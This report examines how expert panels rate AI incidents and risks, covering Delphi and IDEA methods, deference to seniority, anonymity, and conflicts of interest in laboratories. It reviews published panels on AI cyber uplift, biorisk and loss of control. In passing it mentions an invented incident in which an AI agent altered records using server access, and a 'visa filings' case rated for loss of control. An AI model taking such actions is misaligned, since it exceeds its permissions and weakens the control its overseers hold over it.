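The raters in *Beyond the Mandate* each worked through two calibration examples before they began. That may be why they agreed so well, but the test had no group without the examples. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), engineers classified the causes of failures in AI services. Two raters tried a draft rulebook on about a fifth of the incidents, discussed their differences and rewrote the rules. Kappa on a later sample was 0.89, but there is no figure for the draft rules, so how much the rewriting contributed is also unknown. Four technical categories are also easier to apply than five levels of severity.

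No study here compares clearer descriptions with a change of format, so the case for either is indirect, but it seems stronger for clearer descriptions. In the CVSS study, disagreement depended more on the question than on who was answering it. The NIH panels already had private first scores, as NGT and IDEA panels do, but each panel still developed its own meaning for a 4. IDEA has panellists clear up differences in meaning, but two panels can settle on different meanings. Two groups of experts also diverged in a SaferAI pilot on AI risk.

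Pier and colleagues suggest giving every panel a standard set of applications to score, as a benchmark for the other applications. A laboratory could do this with past incidents. The visa filings, for example, might become a reference case with agreed ratings for harm and loss of control, and a sentence explaining each. The CVSS results suggest that many people won't open a separate guide, so these cases could be printed on the rating form.

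The drawback of reference cases is that someone has to decide the disputed question once for everybody, and every later panel will repeat a bad decision. The laboratory should therefore publish its reference cases so that outsiders can challenge them, which is easier than challenging an unwritten understanding among five people. Different organisations would still disagree, because only some definitions of an AI incident include harm that could have happened (*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, 2026).

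### The two-panel check

A laboratory can measure how reliable its panels' ratings are by giving the same cases to two panels that don't communicate. It might take 20 past incidents, from trivial to severe, and randomly split its available specialists into two panels. Both panels get identical files and use the same format. Each panellist records a private rating before the discussion and another after it.

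The laboratory can then compare the panels at both stages. If their median first ratings already differ, the likely causes are the level descriptions, the files or chance variation from having few raters. If the first ratings match and the revised ones don't, the discussions have moved the panels' ratings apart, and the laboratory might do better to report the median of the first ratings. Reading the reasons for the largest differences should show which descriptions need rewriting and which incidents would make good reference cases. The next check has to use new incidents, since the panellists will remember the old ones.

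Twenty cases can reveal only large problems. If the panels match on 16, the 95% interval for their true rate of agreement runs from about 58% to 92%. But if they match on only eight, the laboratory has learned in a few meetings that its ratings depend heavily on who is on the panel.

Laboratories with too few specialists for two panels could exchange a few incident files with a government institute, if confidentiality allows, or ask the same people to rate old cases again after several months, mixed in with new ones as in the CVSS study. Using the same people again would miss any misunderstanding they all share, but it would show whether a case rated 3 this year would have been rated 3 last year, which anyone counting serious incidents over time needs to know.

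## Does structure keep senior members from dominating?

A senior panellist can influence a rating in four ways. She can speak first, so the others start from her rating. People who report to her may keep quiet. Colleagues may defer to her reputation, no matter when she speaks. She may also choose the question, the evidence or the wording of the summary.

| How rank moves the rating | Open discussion | Estimation NGT | Delphi | IDEA |
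|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaking first | Open | Blocked for first estimates, open in the discussion | Blocked | Blocked for first estimates, open in the discussion |
| Silence from people who report to the speaker | Open | Partly blocked: everyone writes an estimate, but may not defend it | Blocked if panellists can't recognise one another | Partly blocked, as in NGT |
| Deference to reputation | Open | Open in the discussion | Blocked if panellists can't recognise one another | Open in person, weaker in writing under codenames |
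| Control of the question, evidence or summary | Open | Open, but a fixed rule sets the final number | Open, with the same exception | Open, with the same exception |

Graefe and Armstrong found small differences between formats, but their student groups had no hierarchy, so the results are weak evidence on whether structure keeps senior members from dominating. The closest evidence comes from peer review, where professors and graduate students judge the same work.

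### Speaking first and staying silent

Private first estimates may protect a panel fairly well against the influence of whoever speaks first. *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions* (2020) tested whether conference reviewers follow the person who opens the discussion, as older research on groups suggested they might. *A randomized controlled trial on anonymizing reviewers to each other*, by Rastogi, Song and colleagues, reports that the 2020 trial found no evidence that they do. These reviewers write independent reviews before they talk, much as NGT and IDEA panellists write down estimates. That may explain the result, but the trial doesn't show what would have happened without the written reviews.

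Researchers know much less about silence from subordinates, because experiments rarely put people on a panel with their boss. In their own trial, Rastogi and colleagues found that junior reviewers posted about as often when colleagues could see their names (0.57 comments per paper) as when they couldn't (0.58). But a graduate student who contradicts a professor at another university risks less than an engineer who contradicts the manager who decides on her promotion.

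NGT and IDEA require that engineer to submit a number, so the chair can't treat her silence as agreement, but they can't make her argue for her rating. In the invented case of the altered records, she might rate the incident a 4 because she knows that the chair's team gave the agent access to the server. Her 4 would count towards the median, but the others might never hear her reason. In Delphi she could give it in writing, without her name. An NGT facilitator can also allow this by collecting unsigned written reasons and reading them out before anyone speaks.

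### Deference to reputation

Rastogi and colleagues ran their trial at a 2022 conference on uncertainty in AI. They randomly assigned papers and reviewers to discussions in which reviewers could or couldn't see one another's names. Some papers had both senior reviewers (professors and professional researchers) and junior reviewers (graduate students and postdoctoral researchers). For these papers, 242 in each condition, the team checked whose first score was closest to the final decision.

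| Whose first score was closest to the decision | Names visible | Names hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Senior reviewers only | 50% | 40% |
| Junior reviewers only | 25% | 29% |
| Tie between seniors and juniors | 25% | 31% |

Hiding the names cut the seniors' lead from 26 percentage points to 11 (p = 0.04). Seniors would have led even without extra influence, because they made up about 60% of reviewers. There were also slightly more seniors in the discussions with visible names, which may explain a little of the difference.

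This is probably the best evidence that anonymity weakens deference among specialists, but it is a single trial. Boudreau (2026), in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, notes that researchers have done little causal work on peer review. The editors who made the final decisions could see every reviewer's name in both conditions, so some of the remaining lead could come from the editors' own deference. A laboratory executive who reads a panel's estimates with names attached could show the same bias.

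Anonymity has another limit. Senior panellists still know their own status, and if they revise their scores less than others do, they have more influence on the final average. In *Social Influence among Experts*, Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues asked medical school faculty to score research proposals, then showed 247 of the faculty invented scores from anonymous "other reviewers". The faculty revised their own scores 47% of the time. Very highly cited reviewers did so 24% less often than the rest, and women did so 13% more often than men.

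Suppose five panellists estimate the chance that an attack succeeds. The chair says 10% and the others say 30%, 30%, 40% and 40%, so the mean is 30%. If all five move halfway to the mean, it stays at 30%. If only the chair doesn't move, the mean falls to 28% after one revision, 26% after two and 17% after ten, even though nobody has learned anything new. Real chairs sometimes revise, so the effect in a two-round panel should be small, but it is still a reason to limit rounds and publish the first estimates.

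### Whoever writes the question

None of the formats stops a senior person from framing the task. Anthropic's visa filings, for example, would probably rate a 1 for harm done but could well rate higher for loss of control. A manager who chooses which of the two to ask about can influence the result before the panel meets, and has more influence than any single panellist.

The evidence file gives her similar power. IDEA panellists do their own research before estimating, which helps when the facts are public. But after an incident inside a laboratory, most of the relevant logs are on the laboratory's systems, and panellists need someone to grant them access.

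A chair can also steer the discussion by choosing who speaks. According to the herding trial's report, some conference chairs ask the reviewer with the most extreme opinion to start the discussion, while others ask the most positive or the most negative reviewer. Giving this job to a facilitator helps only if the facilitator doesn't answer to the chair. A laboratory could bring in a facilitator from outside, let panellists object to the draft question, and circulate every written reason in full with the summary.

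### What makes Delphi panellists revise?

Ideally, panellists would change their estimates because somebody gave a good reason. But the feedback also shows them where the majority stands, and that alone may move them.

Carpenter, Hutchings and colleagues (2007), in *An experimental study of the influence of individual participant characteristics*, measured how far 346 English clinicians in 20 groups moved toward their group's median rating. The clinicians rated treatments for conditions such as chronic back pain from 1 to 9, saw how their group had answered, and rated the treatments again in private. For each point between a clinician's first rating and the group median, the second rating was about 0.3 points closer to the median. A clinician who first gave a rating of 8 in a group with a median of 5 would typically lower it to about 7.

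Some of that would happen without conformity, because anyone who gives an unusually high rating by accident is likely to give a more ordinary one the second time, with or without feedback. Sixteen of the groups also met to discuss their differences, while the other four only received numbers by post. The analysis estimates one average pull for both kinds of group, so it can't separate the effect of hearing reasons from the majority's influence.

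Age made no measurable difference to how much the clinicians revised, but this is a weak test of the effect of seniority. Their average age was 46 and most were within about five years of that, so the study had few very junior or very senior people to compare.

Panellists also give mixed reasons for changing their scores. In three Delphi surveys that Fish (2020) analysed, the most common reason was having had time to reflect (23%). The second was "vicarious thinking" (21%), which roughly means considering the question from someone else's position. About two thirds of those responses mentioned seeing other participants' scores. People may not know why they changed their minds, and most would be reluctant to admit that they followed the majority. Still, the answers about reflection suggest that some revision would happen without feedback.

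A majority that gives reasons can also have little effect. Bolger and colleagues asked 252 people recruited online ten yes-or-no questions about upcoming events. After each answer, participants saw a simulated group that disagreed with them by two to one, with a written reason beside every opinion. They changed just over one in ten answers, and about as many changes were for the worse as for the better. Giving three different arguments for each side instead of one didn't make people more likely to switch, and on one question the arguments mostly led people away from the right answer.

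The yes-or-no format may have limited the changes, since participants couldn't move partway as the clinicians did. Bolger and colleagues add that panellists in real Delphi surveys tend to revise much more. Still, the experiment undermines the idea that good reasoning will reliably persuade people once rank no longer influences them. Good reasoning may persuade them more often when it includes a fact they can check, such as the age of the backups, than when it is an argument about an uncertain future.

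In *Improving the Delphi process*, Bolger and Wright (2011) review the psychology of Delphi panels and conclude that consensus strongly influences the final result and can make it less accurate when a minority is right. Delphi helps only if the panellists furthest from the truth change their estimates more than those closest to it. Bolger and Wright recommend asking panellists for detailed reasoning and feeding it back to the group, and they warn that a panellist's stated confidence may reflect status instead of knowledge. A feedback sheet that lists "95% sure" beside an anonymous estimate could therefore still give senior members more influence.

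Panellists may also stick to an answer because it is theirs. In experiments by Yaniv (2012), people who could tell which of several opinions was their own stuck to it and gave less accurate estimates than people who couldn't. A facilitator could try leaving the "your answer" line off the feedback sheet, but with only five estimates on the page, most panellists will recognise their own.

### Do senior members know more?

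Deferring to respected people would do little harm if they were usually right. Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, tested whether they are. They ran six workshops in Australia and New Zealand, with 123 participants from fields such as public health, biosecurity and frog ecology. After introductions, each participant privately scored everyone's expected performance from 0 to 10. Participants then answered five to ten factual questions from their field, discussed the answers and estimated again, much as in IDEA.

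Participants' ratings of their own expertise correlated strongly with their colleagues' ratings of them (0.68 to 0.94 across the workshops), even where most participants were strangers who had heard an introduction of about a minute. Participants with more years of experience also tended to get higher ratings from colleagues.

Those scores were poor predictors of accuracy. The correlation between status and error ranged from −0.39 to 0.22 before the discussion and from −0.47 to 0.12 after it. A negative correlation means that more respected people tended to be closer to the truth. None of the correlations was statistically significant.

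Burgman and colleagues conclude, a little too strongly, that testing is the only way to find the accurate people. With 20 people in a workshop, a correlation must be about 0.44 to reach significance, so a moderate link could easily have gone undetected in each workshop, and a test of five to ten questions is a noisy measure of skill. Combining the six workshops gives a correlation of about −0.19 in the first round and −0.18 in the second, both just short of significance. Respected experts may well be slightly better. With a correlation of that size, the more respected of two panellists would be more accurate about 56% of the time, assuming both measures follow a bell curve.

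In the reef study, Hemming and colleagues found no clear difference in performance by title, age or employer. People who had written at least one technical report or scientific paper did appear better calibrated than people who had written none. This might justify a minimum standard for joining a panel, but not extra weight for its most eminent member.

Senior people can also gain from listening. In the frog workshop, a group of only 13, the respected participants did slightly worse than the others before the discussion and better afterwards, mainly because several of the most experienced improved a great deal.

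### Weighting by rank or by test results

None of these studies directly compared weighting experts by rank with weighting them by tested performance, but the indirect evidence favours tested performance. Performance weights beat equal weights in about three quarters of case studies when researchers checked them on new questions, and status was only weakly linked to accuracy in Burgman's workshops.

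Senior staff may not like being tested. Only one of Burgman and colleagues' 124 participants refused to let the group see and use their estimates, but those participants weren't being compared with people they manage. A laboratory could avoid some embarrassment by having an outside facilitator keep the scores and tell the panel only the combined result.

When a senior member has relevant knowledge, sharing her evidence with the panel is better than giving her estimate extra weight. Suppose five panellists are estimating a repair bill. Four say $500,000, and a senior investigator says $2 million because she has seen the bills from three similar incidents. The plain mean is $800,000, and counting her estimate twice raises it to $1 million. If she shows the others those bills, they can move towards $2 million if they find the comparison convincing, or she can lower her estimate if they know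 of a reason why this incident is different.

Weights are even harder to justify for severity ratings, because there are no known correct answers to test panellists against. Giving the chair's rating of 2 double weight would only shift the result toward her interpretation of the scale.

### The case against anonymity

Anonymity can hide relevant expertise, such as whether a comment about backups comes from the person who runs the server, but names also reveal rank, which people seem to treat as a stronger sign of knowledge than it is. A facilitator can convey the expertise without the name by checking the source of each comment and adding a short label, such as "has restored this database before". In the conference trial, reviewers reported understanding one another's opinions about equally well with and without names (4.06 and 4.03 out of 5), although only 23% of those surveyed replied.

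Sackman made a different objection, that anonymity weakens responsibility. He called the result "circular buck-passing", in which the study director only reports what the group thinks, each panellist can blame nameless colleagues, and the client had no part in it. Conference reviewers showed no sign of slacking when their names were hidden from one another, rating their colleagues' effort at 3.37 out of 5, against 3.17 with names visible, a difference well within chance. But the editors still knew the reviewers' names, which suggests a sensible compromise in which panellists are anonymous to one another while the facilitator records every name. Panellists may still write differently if they expect outsiders to read that record.

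Sackman also complained that Delphi suppresses argument. Panellists can take part without justifying an answer, and often only those with extreme answers have to explain themselves. He thought that a panel exploring a new subject should instead prod the conformists and reward the outliers. This is a good criticism of a questionnaire that collects only numbers, but it isn't really about anonymity. In the conference trial, anonymous reviewers posted slightly more than named ones (0.53 comments per paper against 0.46, p = 0.051), and their posts were just as polite.

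Anonymity may fail in a small field, and this is the hardest objection to answer. Five colleagues who have argued about AI agents for years will recognise one another's favourite points. The facilitator can paraphrase comments to disguise who wrote them, but then the panel depends even more on the facilitator's judgement. A larger panel makes guessing harder, if the laboratory can find enough people who understand the incident.

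A laboratory can at least check whether panellists recognised each other's comments. After the final round, the facilitator could show each of the five panellists the other four's comments and ask who wrote which. Someone matching names at random would get one right on average. If most panellists get three or four right, the panel wasn't anonymous in practice, and the laboratory shouldn't call it anonymous.

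### When everyone works for the same company

Suppose the anonymity holds, and a laboratory asks five employees whether a new model is too dangerous to release. The laboratory earns money from releases, and some of the five may own shares in it or have spent a year building the model. A private form protects an employee who thinks the model is dangerous but doesn't want to say so in front of her manager, but it doesn't correct the judgment of an employee who sincerely believes the model is safe because she would like it to be.

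Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, found that this kind of sincere bias is easy to produce. Affiliation with an interested party shifted people's private judgements as well as their public ones, even when they had clear incentives to be objective. Moore and colleagues infer that participants believed their own biased assessments. The experiments didn't involve AI companies, but employees with money and years of work at stake seem unlikely to be less affected.

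Averaging doesn't remove the bias either, because the whole panel shares it. If all five members rate half a level too low because they want the release to go ahead, their mean will also be half a level too low, as would the mean of fifty employees with the same bias.

The lean may not always be towards safety. Sackman describes a Delphi study on the social effects of multinational computer systems. The researchers who ran it admitted that their 56 panellists, most of them active in the field, were probably biased towards making it look important. A team that studies dangerous capabilities could have a similar reason to find them. Carpenter and colleagues also cite several studies in which clinicians who provide a treatment rate it higher than those who don't. Most of these studies found that the gap stayed the same or narrowed between rounds, so panels can't rely on a second round to remove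 it.

One remedy is to include people who don't work for the laboratory. Outsiders whom the laboratory pays, or who hope for another invitation, aren't fully independent, but they have less at stake in a release. According to an article in Scientific American, leaders who can't remove a conflict of interest should open their decision-making to public scrutiny. Public scrutiny is harder when the evidence includes details that could help an attacker, so a laboratory may have to rely on a few outsiders with access to the full file.

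One or two outsiders on a panel of employees would be outnumbered and could shift toward the majority's ratings. Running the two-panel check with employees on one panel and outsiders on the other would be more informative. A difference between the panels' ratings wouldn't prove bias, since the employees may know more about the system. The facilitator should look for facts behind the employees' lower ratings, such as a safeguard that the file left out, share them with the outsiders and ask for new ratings. If the outsiders still say 4 and the employees still say 2, the laboratory should report both ratings, because a combined rating of 3 would hide the disagreement from readers.

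## What happened when AI risk panels used Delphi and IDEA?

Since 2025, a few research groups have run Delphi and IDEA panels on AI risk and published the results. These panels all judged hazards, for example by estimating how much a more capable model would help an attacker, and none rated an incident that had already happened.

SaferAI, a research organisation that works on AI risk management, has run two IDEA panels on cyberattacks. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot that fitted into one online workshop. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025; cited by some authors as Barrett et al.) describes a much longer one. MIT FutureTech used Delphi for its survey on 24 AI risks, and *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial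 Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

| | SaferAI pilot | SaferAI cyber panel | MIT Delphi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | IDEA, in a two-hour workshop | IDEA, mostly in panellists' own time | Delphi, three online rounds |
| Experts approached | 20 | 43 | 826, plus open calls |
| Experts who took part | 9 | 9 | 272 |
| What each one judged | One probability, at five levels of AI capability | Ten factors, at five levels of AI capability | The severity of risks in their own field, in two scenarios |

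Researchers can recruit and run such panels, but many experts decline or drop out. Of the eleven experts who accepted the invitation to the pilot, two couldn't attend and two more left after the first hour. Only nine of 43 agreed to join the longer cyber panel, which required weeks of work. In the MIT survey, 163 of the 826 people whom the team invited directly or through colleagues completed it (20%). Of all 272 participants, 214 finished all three rounds (79%). Laboratories need outsiders to offset the bias of their own staff, but they can require only their staff to attend.

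### The pilot: two groups, one set of evidence

The pilot covered one step of an attack, in which a criminal group that has already tricked its way into a large company's systems has to build and install malware. The organisers told the panellists that the group would succeed 25% of the time without AI, a figure from professional forecasters in another study. The panellists estimated how likely the group would be to succeed with a language model's help.

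The evidence about the model came from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles. Cybench measures each puzzle's difficulty by the time the fastest human team took to solve it. The organisers chose five puzzles, with times ranging from seven minutes to five and a half hours, and asked panellists to assume for each one that it was the hardest the model could solve. For each puzzle, panellists had 7.5 minutes to read about it and write down an estimate with a short reason, five minutes for discussion, and 2.5 minutes to revise their estimates.

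Murray and colleagues divided the panellists into two groups that received the same material. Seven people answered every question, but the team later excluded two who had misread it. The table shows the published estimates, in per cent, before and after each discussion.

| Panellist | 7 min | 42 min | 2 h 3 min | 4 h 4 min | 5 h 30 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (group A) | 30 → 28 | 55 → 45 | 40 → 40 | 55 → 60 | 65 → 70 |
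| 2 (group A) | 28 → 29 | 40 → 41 | – | – | – |
| 3 (group A) | 35 → 28 | 35 → 35 | 30 → 32 | 40 → 55 | 70 → 70 |
| 4 (group A) | 27 → 28 | 42 → 45 | 50 → 45 | 60 → 60 | 75 → 75 |
| 5 (group B) | 25 → 25.5 | 27 → 27 | 30 → 30 | 35 → 33 | 37 → 38 |
| 6 (group B) | 75 → 30 | 25.1 → 28 | – | – | – |
| 7 (group B) | 25.5 → 25.5 | 30 → 28 | 30 → 30 | 32 → 33 | 38 → 38 |

Discussion usually changed the estimates little. The panellists revised 19 of these 29 estimates, but only seven by five points or more. By far the largest revision was panellist 6's, from 75% to 30% on the easiest puzzle. A model that can only just solve a seven-minute puzzle is unlikely to triple a criminal group's chances, so the 75% was probably a misunderstanding that the discussion cleared up. But panellist 6 gave no written reason, and may instead have given in to two colleagues who both said about 25%.

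The two groups drew opposite conclusions from the harder puzzles. Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical skills, so a model that solves hard problems would help them a great deal. Group B thought each puzzle is an isolated challenge, whereas real malware work is messy and involves many connected problems. It also thought few people know how to use a model effectively. For the hardest puzzle, group A's revised estimates averaged 72% and group B's 38%. If nothing else changed, the expected harm from such attacks would nearly triple under group A's average and rise by about half under group B's.

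Murray and colleagues explain that the groups converged on these views separately, in discussion. The table suggests that they had begun to diverge early. On the second puzzle, group A's first estimates averaged 43% and group B's 27%, before either group had discussed that puzzle. Both groups had already discussed the first puzzle, however, which could have influenced these estimates. Next to a first estimate for the last puzzle, panellist 5 wrote of having learned "from discussion" to ask whether a puzzle resembles a real network, and to worry less about how hard it is. So only the first estimates for the first puzzle could have been independent. A panel with several items should collect all its first estimates before it discusses any of them.

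Luck may also explain part of the gap, because only five people rated the last three puzzles. If five people with fixed opinions were split at random into groups of three and two, the two with the lowest estimates would form the smaller group one time in ten.

The paper's summary makes the split hard to see. Murray and colleagues conclude that a model able to solve the hardest Cybench puzzles would raise the probability of success to 40–65%, which suggests that the experts roughly agreed on a middle value. But on the hardest puzzle in the pilot, all five revised estimates lie outside that range, two at 38% and three at 70% or more.

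Some of the disagreement came from the wording, which left panellists asking how good the company's defences were, how long the attackers had, and whether the model had to solve the puzzle every time or just once. Some panellists also felt tempted to raise their estimates with each puzzle because the puzzles came in order of difficulty. Panellist 1 resisted and lowered their estimate from 45% to 40% on the third puzzle because it seemed tedious rather than creative.

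Better wording and a shuffled order would fix those problems, but the groups would still disagree about what puzzles reveal about real crime. Murray and colleagues think more puzzles of this kind won't help. They recommend tests closer to real attacks, such as uplift studies, which compare how people perform with and without a model.

### The cyber panel: fifty estimates each

SaferAI's second panel had far more time. Its nine members made their estimates alone, met online to discuss them, and then revised them alone. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, led the meeting.

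The panel judged one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms. Murray and colleagues had broken it into ten factors, including the number of attackers, the number of attacks each attempts per year, the chance of success at each step and the damage per attack. Panellists estimated every factor for models at five levels of capability, or 50 estimates per round. In the first round, each estimate consisted of IDEA's four figures and a written reason, so each panellist had to produce 200 numbers and 50 reasons.

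A few answers suggest tiredness or confusion. One panellist gave a figure a third of the baseline without AI, which would mean that AI made attackers less dangerous. Another gave the same answer for one factor at all five levels of capability. That panellist may also have been tired, or may have concluded, as group B did in the pilot, that the test has little bearing on the real task.

The panellists disagreed much more about counts and amounts, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. For counts and amounts, the disagreement also grew as the hypothetical model became more capable. Murray and colleagues note that this could simply be because a probability can't exceed 1, while a count has no upper limit.

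Whatever the cause, the difference affects the result because the factors multiply. Suppose that estimates of the success rate run from 30% to 60%, and estimates of the number of attackers from 50 to 1,000. The first disagreement changes the expected harm by a factor of two and the second by a factor of 20, so a facilitator with one hour for discussion should spend most of it on the counts. Very small probabilities are an exception. If two panellists put the chance of success at 0.1% and 1%, they are less than one percentage point apart, but that difference alone changes the expected harm tenfold.

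High estimates also strongly influenced the total. When Murray and colleagues used the panel's answers to simulate yearly damage, the mean exceeded at least three quarters of the simulated results. A laboratory that saw only the mean could be acting largely on the views of the one or two most worried panellists.

The team also checked whether panellists were less sure when they disagreed with the group. For each panellist, they calculated the correlation between the width of the range and the distance from the best estimate to the group's mean. The correlations ran from 0.08 (almost no relationship) to 0.8 (a strong tendency to give wider ranges when further from the group), with a mean of 0.38.

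Murray and colleagues consider a high correlation reasonable for people who all have the same information. But a panellist who knows something the others don't should give an unusual estimate and a narrow range, and would get a low score for it. The measure also can't show who was right, since the whole group may be wrong. Part of the correlation may come from differences in units, because a factor measured in millions of dollars has wider ranges and larger distances than a probability unless the analysts first put them on a common scale. The measure is more useful to the facilitator, who can use it to find panellists with narrow ranges far from the group and ask what they know.

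Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet. They published the numbers so that other experts can say which ones they disagree with.

### Many narrow questions or one broad one?

Making fifty estimates for one scenario is a lot of work, so a laboratory could instead describe the model to its panel and ask how much damage it would cause in a year. A commenter on SaferAI's post *Quantitative AI risk assessment* argued that asking experts this directly would be much more informative. For example, attacks might become far more frequent once they are profitable, and defenders might improve their security after heavy losses. Multiplying separate estimates can easily miss both effects.

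Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, argue for narrow questions because experts have fewer things to keep in mind when answering each one. The answers also show where the risk comes from, so a laboratory can see which step to make harder and which test to run next. In a similar exercise, Halstead and Righetti (2025), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, combined case studies, a multi-part risk model and a pilot survey of security experts and forecasters. The main bottleneck they identified for attackers, which a single figure for total damage would not have revealed, is finding flaws that let a worm spread through widely used software without anyone clicking on anything.

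Murray and colleagues also acknowledge that a list of steps leaves out routes nobody thought of, which an expert might allow for when answering a broad question. They add that two experts may picture different methods for the same step, so their combined answers may describe an attack that makes no sense as a whole.

Whether one broad estimate or the product of several narrow ones is more accurate depends partly on how the errors combine. Suppose a broad estimate is typically wrong by a factor of 3, and each of four narrow estimates by a factor of 1.5. If the four errors are independent, they partly cancel out and the product is typically wrong by a factor of about 2.25. If all four estimates are too low by a factor of 1.5, the product is too low by a factor of about 5. Narrow questions are therefore a poor choice for a panel whose members share a bias, such as five employees who all want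 a release to go ahead.

Multiplying the averages of factors that depend on one another causes a different error. Suppose a panel thinks a new model is equally likely to help attackers a little (100 attempts a year, 10% of them successful) or a lot (1,000 attempts, 50% successful). The expected number of successful attacks is 255 a year. But multiplying the average number of attempts, 550, by the average success rate, 30%, gives only 165.

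Murray and colleagues say their method doesn't yet measure this link. Their simulation reduces the problem by drawing all the factors from one panellist at a time, so if a panellist expects both more attacks and more successes, those answers stay together. But it doesn't capture a single panellist's belief that the two would rise or fall together.

SaferAI replied to the commenter that panellists had said narrower questions were easier to reason about, and that some older research found they give better estimates. But the team didn't know whether combining the narrow answers would cancel out the gain in accuracy, and it lacked the time and money to test this. A panel could ask both kinds of question with little extra work. If a panellist's narrow answers multiply to $2 billion and her broad answer was $200 million, she has good reason to look for a mistake.

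### The MIT Delphi: broad questions for 272 experts

The MIT survey asked broad questions. For each risk, panellists divided 100 points among the five severity levels to show how bad they expected the harm to be over five years. They did this once assuming that organisations would carry on as they are, and again assuming that organisations would take pragmatic steps to reduce the risk. Panellists rated only risks they knew about, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163.

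The three rounds ran from September to November 2025. Between rounds, panellists saw charts of the answers and a summary of the comments, with the anonymous comments underneath. They could check the summary against the comments, which makes it harder for the facilitator to leave out an awkward argument.

Saeri and colleagues report the panel's final answers but not how much they changed between rounds, so it is unclear what the second and third rounds achieved. Unchanged answers would also be hard to interpret, because the survey form already contained each panellist's earlier answers, and a panellist could have left them alone out of either conviction or haste. The team has made its data public, so others may be able to measure the change.

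With no new safeguards, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. It put the chance at 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks. With pragmatic safeguards, five risks stayed above 10%.

"Catastrophe" here covers events as different as more than a million deaths and financial losses of $100 billion. Cybercrime already does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, as Murray and colleagues note in SaferAI's cyber report. If the damage comes to $500 billion a year, AI would reach $100 billion by causing 4% of it over five years. Two panellists could both have put 20 points on level 5, one thinking of such cybercrime losses and the other of a million deaths.

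Saeri and colleagues recognise this problem, warning that the same level may not be equally bad for different kinds of harm and that panellists may have pictured different ways of reaching it. They first set the financial threshold for a catastrophe at $10 billion, but six experts who tested the survey found that too low because some risks already cause more damage than that every year. They raised it to $100 billion, which created the gap between levels 4 and 5.

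The team calls the 10% line a reference level for comparing risks, "not an objective threshold", and warns that small changes to the scale could move a risk across it. False information, for example, got 12.8%, with a 95% interval from 8.9% to 18.1%. But the team also argues that many safety frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years as intolerable, which uses the line as a threshold. The public summary, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, repeats the finding and that argument but omits the warning.

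Readers also can't add the 18 risks together. If each catastrophe had a 10% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 85%, but it would be only 10% if a shared cause made them always happen together. The panel didn't estimate the combined chance, and Saeri and colleagues caution against inferring that it is high.

The panel may also have been more worried than experts in general, because some members had volunteered and all rated risks in their own field. Saeri and colleagues cite research in which specialists gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters did. They also found their results broadly consistent with those of forecasting platforms, but only to within a factor of ten, which is so loose a check that true figures of 2% and 20% would both pass it.

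One of the 24 risks was harm to AI systems themselves. The severity scale had no category for such harm, and the comments showed that panellists had interpreted the question in different ways. They still gave ratings, which the team left out of its charts. Panellists will usually give a rating even when the question is flawed, so someone has to read their reasons before using the ratings.

### Panels on biology and loss of control

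*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* describes a panel on biological risk that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2025 with 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%. This estimate rose to 1.5% if language models reached several capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

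Most participants didn't expect AI to surpass human performance on the virology test until after 2030, but it had already done so, according to an article republished by Wish Pittsburgh. The panel's reasoning therefore implied a risk above 0.3%, though not necessarily as high as 1.5%, because the higher figure also depended on other capabilities. A panel that rates a hazard should check which conditions in its forecasts have already been met before it reports a baseline.

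*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimated that certain AI capabilities might raise the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.0%. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the report and gave similar median figures, with high uncertainty. Their agreement is weaker support than it sounds, because the report already contained an estimate that may have anchored theirs.

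There seems to be no published IDEA panel on loss of control. The closest result is from the MIT survey, where panellists put the chance of catastrophe from AI that pursues its own goals at 9% with pragmatic safeguards, about eight percentage points lower than without them. SaferAI expects its method to work for loss of control, but has tested it in depth only on cyberattacks. Unlike cyberattacks, which criminals carried out against companies before AI could help them, loss of control has no pre-AI baseline because it can't happen without an AI system.

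### Can anyone check the answers?

Neither SaferAI's panels nor the MIT survey can show that its estimates are accurate, because the MIT questions run until 2030 and SaferAI's estimates concern the difference a model makes to criminals' success, which nobody observes directly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve more than half of the Cybench puzzles by late 2025, but that didn't show how often criminals would succeed with its help. The studies had no comparison group that used open discussion, so they can't show that Delphi or IDEA improved the estimates.

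SaferAI tried an indirect check. Before sending twelve probabilities to a cybersecurity expert for review, the team falsified three of them and the reasons given for them. The expert objected to all three. This suggests that he could spot bad estimates, but he was only one person, and the figures were baselines for attacks without AI, where past cases give some guidance.

The best evidence on accuracy comes from Active Site's randomised trial of how access to language models affects people's laboratory skills. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, superforecasters predicted the outcome more accurately than biosecurity or virology experts. Once the superforecasters and experts had seen the results and one another's forecasts, their estimates of biological risk moved much closer together. It is unclear how much of this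 came from the new evidence and how much from seeing the other forecasts. The trial tested only their predictions about laboratory skill, not their estimates of how likely an epidemic is.

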